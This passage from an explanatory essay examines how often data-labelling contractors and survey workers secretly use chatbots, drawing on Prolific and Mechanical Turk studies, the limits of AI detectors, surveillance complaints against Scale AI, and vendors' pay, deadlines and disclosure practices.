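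Other reports suggest that Scale had qualified people but used them badly. *The Meta-Scale AI Partnership*, by the sociologist Antonio Casilli on casilli.fr, cites a year-long investigation by the news organisation Africa Uncensored, which found that thousands of highly qualified recruits had sat idle for months while others did the work for minimal pay.

Scale did lose its largest customers, though apparently not because of the spam. Meta bought 49% of the company in June 2025, and Google then ended its relationship with Scale. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI also confirmed that month that it was phasing out its work with Scale, but OpenAI had begun doing so before Meta's investment, and Scale had supplied only a small fraction of OpenAI's data.

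### How common is it?

Nobody outside the vendors can measure AI use on projects like these. The closest substitute is research on crowd workers, who do small paid tasks online, including many surveys and experiments for academics.

The first estimate came from an experiment with 44 people. In June 2023, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, $1 for each summary of a medical abstract. They trained a classifier on earlier human summaries and ones from ChatGPT, and checked its results against the workers' recorded keystrokes. A month later, a larger team repeated the test on Prolific, a platform researchers use to recruit participants. Both studies used a task that is laborious for people and easy for a chatbot, so we can't infer much about other kinds of work from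 either estimate.

Surveys have since become the main worry. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which a third of participants on a major platform said they had used AI to answer open-ended questions. According to *Detecting the Use of Generative AI in Crowdsourced Surveys* (2025), a comparison of seven surveys found significantly more AI-generated answers in those run after 2022 than in earlier ones. *The Influence of Fraudulent AI-Generated Responses on Software Engineering Surveys* (2026) describes suspicious answers in four surveys from 2025 and 2026, despite Prolific's approval thresholds and attention checks.

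The best measurement so far comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers who used the chatbot at least weekly with their records on the platform. The matched records showed whether a worker had consulted ChatGPT during a study and whether its output had contributed to an answer, so the measurement didn't depend on AI detectors or workers' honesty.

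| Study | Material | AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Veselovsky and colleagues, June 2023 | 46 summaries on Mechanical Turk | 33–46% of summaries |
| Veselovsky and colleagues, July 2023 | 168 summaries on Prolific | 33–35% of summaries |
| 2025 study cited in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* | Participants' own reports | 34% of people, on open-ended questions |
| Sehgal and colleagues, survey, July 2026 | 2,500 Prolific workers | 11% of people when asked directly, 14% when asked indirectly |
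| Sehgal and colleagues, chat histories, December 2022 to February 2026 | 712,930 submissions by 408 workers | 1% of submissions, 68% of people at least once |

Most of the apparent conflict disappears when we separate the share of workers who have used AI from the share of tasks they used it on. Two-thirds of the workers had used ChatGPT on a study at least once, but only 13.5% had used it on 2% or more of their submissions. The rate did not rise over more than three years.

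The survey shows how little AI use people admit. To ask indirectly, Sehgal and colleagues gave participants a list of statements and asked only how many were true, so no one had to admit to a particular one. Some lists included a statement about using AI on a study, and the estimate was the difference in average count between those lists and the rest. About 63% of those surveyed used ChatGPT weekly. If 68% of these weekly users had used it on a study, as the donors had, that would be about 43% of the whole sample, or three to four times what either method found. Some people may have forgotten asking a chatbot one question a year earlier.

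The 1% figure could be too low. Three-quarters of the donors also used another AI service more than once a month, and the researchers did not see those histories. People who cheat heavily might also be less willing to share their records, though those who declined used ChatGPT about as often as those who agreed.

It is probably too low for AI training work. Many online studies are short and ask for people's opinions, while Katya's tasks took hours and called for polished text. On Prolific, longer, better-paid submissions were more likely to involve AI.

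Dismissing the worst offenders could still prevent much of the AI use. Of the 408 workers, 21 accounted for 64% of the affected submissions, and excluding them lowered the overall rate from 1% to 0.4%. But a vendor would first have to identify such workers, and researchers on Prolific mostly did not. They approved 99.6% of the AI-assisted submissions, about the same share as for other submissions, and paid for all 60 where the instructions were known to have banned AI.

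### Asking people not to

The 2023 Prolific team also tested ways of preventing AI use. They divided 720 workers into nine groups, which differed in what the instructions said about AI and in how hard the page made it to copy the text into a chatbot. They then used the classifier to estimate the share of AI summaries in each group.

| Instruction | No obstacle | Text shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
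|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about AI | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| Indirect: use your own words | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct: do not use AI | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

A direct request or an obstacle alone had little effect, but together they cut AI use by over 40%. About one summary in six still came from AI under the strictest conditions. The hint about using one's own words made no significant difference. Each group had only about 80 people, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

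Preventing AI use also had drawbacks. Among the summaries that appeared to be written by people, those from workers who had been told directly not to use AI kept fewer of the essential terms. This may be because the classifier missed some AI summaries in the other groups, which would have raised those groups' scores. Veselovsky and colleagues also warned that strict measures could make the remaining users more reluctant to admit using AI. As it was, only 11 of the 31 workers whose submissions showed the clearest signs of AI admitted it when asked afterwards.

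The researchers wrote that their estimates would not last, and these results are now mainly of historical interest. AI tools have become easier to use alongside any web page, so the obstacles probably work less well than they did. A clear rule still seems better than a vague one.

### How far to trust a detector

Evidence supports the instruction to avoid detectors. In 2023 GPTZero recognised only 6 of 10 summaries that Veselovsky and colleagues generated with ChatGPT. OpenAI's detector recognised 26% of AI-written texts, and the company withdrew it that July because of its low accuracy. A classifier that Veselovsky and colleagues trained on this one task was right 99% of the time, so detection can work when the detector is trained on many human and AI answers to the same question. A vendor with thousands of different tasks seldom has enough answers to each one to do this.

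The commercial tools have changed since then, but researchers who use them remain cautious. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) warns that detection scores are only probabilities and can't fully replace human judgement. According to *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, existing detectors are designed for long texts, not short, fragmentary survey answers. Sehgal and colleagues note that detection tools "disagree markedly".

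When cheating is rare, even a fairly good detector can flag more honest people than cheats. Suppose a detector catches 80% of AI-written tasks and wrongly flags 2% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 tasks involve AI, it will flag 80 of the 100 AI tasks and 198 of the 9,900 human ones, so about 71% of its flags will be wrong. If 28% of the tasks involve AI, as in the 2023 experiment without precautions, about 6% will be wrong. A vendor therefore can't know how much to trust a detector until it knows roughly how many of its workers cheat.

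Looking at a worker's overall pattern of flags partly solves this problem. If the detector makes its mistakes at random, an honest worker has less than one chance in 1,000 of having three or more tasks out of ten flagged. In a project with 10,000 honest contractors, this would still happen to about nine people.

But someone whose natural style resembles a chatbot's will be wrongly suspected repeatedly, and the pattern will look damning. Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford found in 2023 that seven detectors, on average, labelled more than half of a set of English exam essays by non-native speakers as AI-generated. Human reviewers can make the same mistake and remain confident in their judgment, because they may never learn that they were wrong.

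No detector can help with a rating either, because a score of four out of five has no writing style. Prolific's optional detector covers only open-ended questions, but about half of the AI-assisted submissions in the Prolific study included choices, scores or exact answers. Scores are also a large part of what contractors on Project Lily produce.

### Accused without being told why

A contractor who loses work over "authenticity" without knowing which task looked suspicious, or why, can't produce the notes that might clear things up. The contractor may therefore be penalized before giving the explanation that Bovens's definition of accountability calls for. Mercor said it acts once it has confirmed AI use, but did not explain in its statement what counts as confirmation.

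A vendor could keep its warning signs secret, to avoid helping people who intend to cheat, and still hear the worker out. Reviewers could ask the worker in a short call to explain the reasoning behind a disputed answer. Some platforms already have people available for this. A screenwriter who trained AI models in early 2026, quoted by Longreads, described queuing in a 24-hour video call to talk a task through with a reviewer.

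Vendors could also test the reviewers by mixing in some tasks they know were done by people and some they know were done by AI. This would show how often reviewers wrongly accuse people of using AI, and so how far to trust them when they "confirm" it. The test would cost little compared with what vendors spend on the data.

The other option is to record how people work. Scale AI's platform Outlier has more than 900,000 freelancers. Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Complaints Against Scale AI* (2026) summarises a Reuters report on complaints that the privacy group noyb filed with regulators in four European countries on 27 October 2026. The complaints allege that up to 19 trackers record a worker's keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds. Researchers found that the resulting file could be turned into a video of the whole session. Workers also had to send identity documents and video of their faces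 to an outside firm, and repeat the check without being told why.

A recording like that is better evidence than a reviewer's hunch, and it could clear an honest worker as easily as expose a dishonest one. But it also means heavy surveillance of 900,000 people to catch a minority. EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026) reports that the complaints also concern workers' unanswered requests for their data, while Scale says that it discloses its practices and that contributors have to consent. If workers can't get their own records, the recordings can be used only against them. No ruling from the regulators has been reported yet.

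### Pay and deadlines

The vendors' working conditions give people reasons to cut corners. Katya's first project stopped two days after she started. Her second offer came on a Sunday. The training call was 45 minutes after she signed the contract, and she worked until she had to sleep. Another worker, waiting for tasks at 7 pm, asked how long they would last, because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not" (same feature, quoted in the blog Almost Social, 2026). The screenwriter quoted by Longreads was hired for and dismissed from seven projects on four platforms between February and April 2026. Mercor responded that it tries to give workers as much notice as possible.

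Rates can fall without warning too. Business Insider reported that Mercor's Musen project, which employed more than 5,000 people at its peak, ended earlier than workers expected. Contractors then received offers for a similar project at $16 an hour, $5 less than before. Mercor called the information inaccurate. One worker who accepted said the work was functionally the same, according to Futurism's *Short Changed*. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report by the union AWU-CWA and the advocacy group TechEquity, lists time pressure, unpaid training and unclear evaluation among the complaints of American data workers.

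Low pay doesn't fully explain hidden AI use, though. Some of OpenAI's contractors earn more than $50 an hour, and the experts who answered its hardest questions earned twice that. On Prolific, better-paid submissions were more likely to involve AI, even after the researchers controlled for completion time. This is only a correlation, and better-paid tasks may be harder, but it suggests that a vendor couldn't end hidden AI use just by raising its rates.

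Deadlines may matter more, and they also make accusations less reliable. Reviewers on OpenAI's projects treat very fast work as a possible sign of AI use, but a contractor who fears that the tasks will run out by morning also has reason to work fast. The pressure that tempts some contractors to use a chatbot therefore makes honest ones look guilty. A vendor would reduce both problems by setting a realistic minimum time for each task and paying for it.

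### What laboratories publish about their vendors

Outsiders learned about the dismissals and Scale's spam from leaked documents and anonymous workers. A laboratory could have disclosed both in the technical report, often called a system card, that it publishes with a new model.

Anthropic's system card for Claude 4, published in May 2025, lists data from labelling services and paid contractors among its training sources. According to the card, Anthropic works only with platforms that share its belief in fair pay and commit to safe working practices. The card gives no figures for how much of the contractors' work was AI-written or how much Anthropic rejected.

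Readers could learn a good deal from three numbers: the share of tasks that reviewers rejected for suspected AI use, the reviewers' error rate on test cases, and the amount of data that the laboratory discarded after dismissals. Publishing them would not reveal what a model was trained on. A vendor would not want to be the only one to publish them, because a careful vendor that catches more cheating would look worse than a careless one. The laboratory is better placed to do so, since it can require all its suppliers to count the same way.

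What happens to a dismissed contractor's earlier work also matters. European regulators rejected all of GVK Biosciences' records, not just the falsified ones. In its statement, Mercor mentioned removing the expert but did not mention the work the expert had already delivered. The laboratory could easily delete that data before training, but deleting it afterwards would not remove what the model had learned from it unless the model was retrained.

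### The five questions

| Question | OpenAI and Mercor | Google and Scale AI |
|---|---|---|
| Was the use disclosed? | No: contractors hid it, and it is not public how much Mercor finds or reports to OpenAI | No: contributors hid it, and Scale says that it removed spam before delivery |
| Does a named party answer? | Partly: Mercor defends its ban and its checks, but has not accounted publicly for AI work that got past them | Partly: Scale disputed the reporting but did not explain what had gone wrong |
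| Can outsiders check? | Hardly: the contracts, review records and data are private, and the public evidence came from leaks | Hardly: *Inc.* had internal documents, but nobody outside can see what reached Google |
| Did the consequence reach those who could have prevented it? | Partly: contractors lost their work, while those who set the pay and deadlines faced no known penalty | Mostly no: many spammers got paid, and Scale lost customers after Meta's investment, not because of spam |
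| Was the record corrected? | Unclear: Mercor removes the worker, but what happens to the worker's earlier answers is not public | Unclear: Scale says that its safeguards worked, and Google's training data is private |
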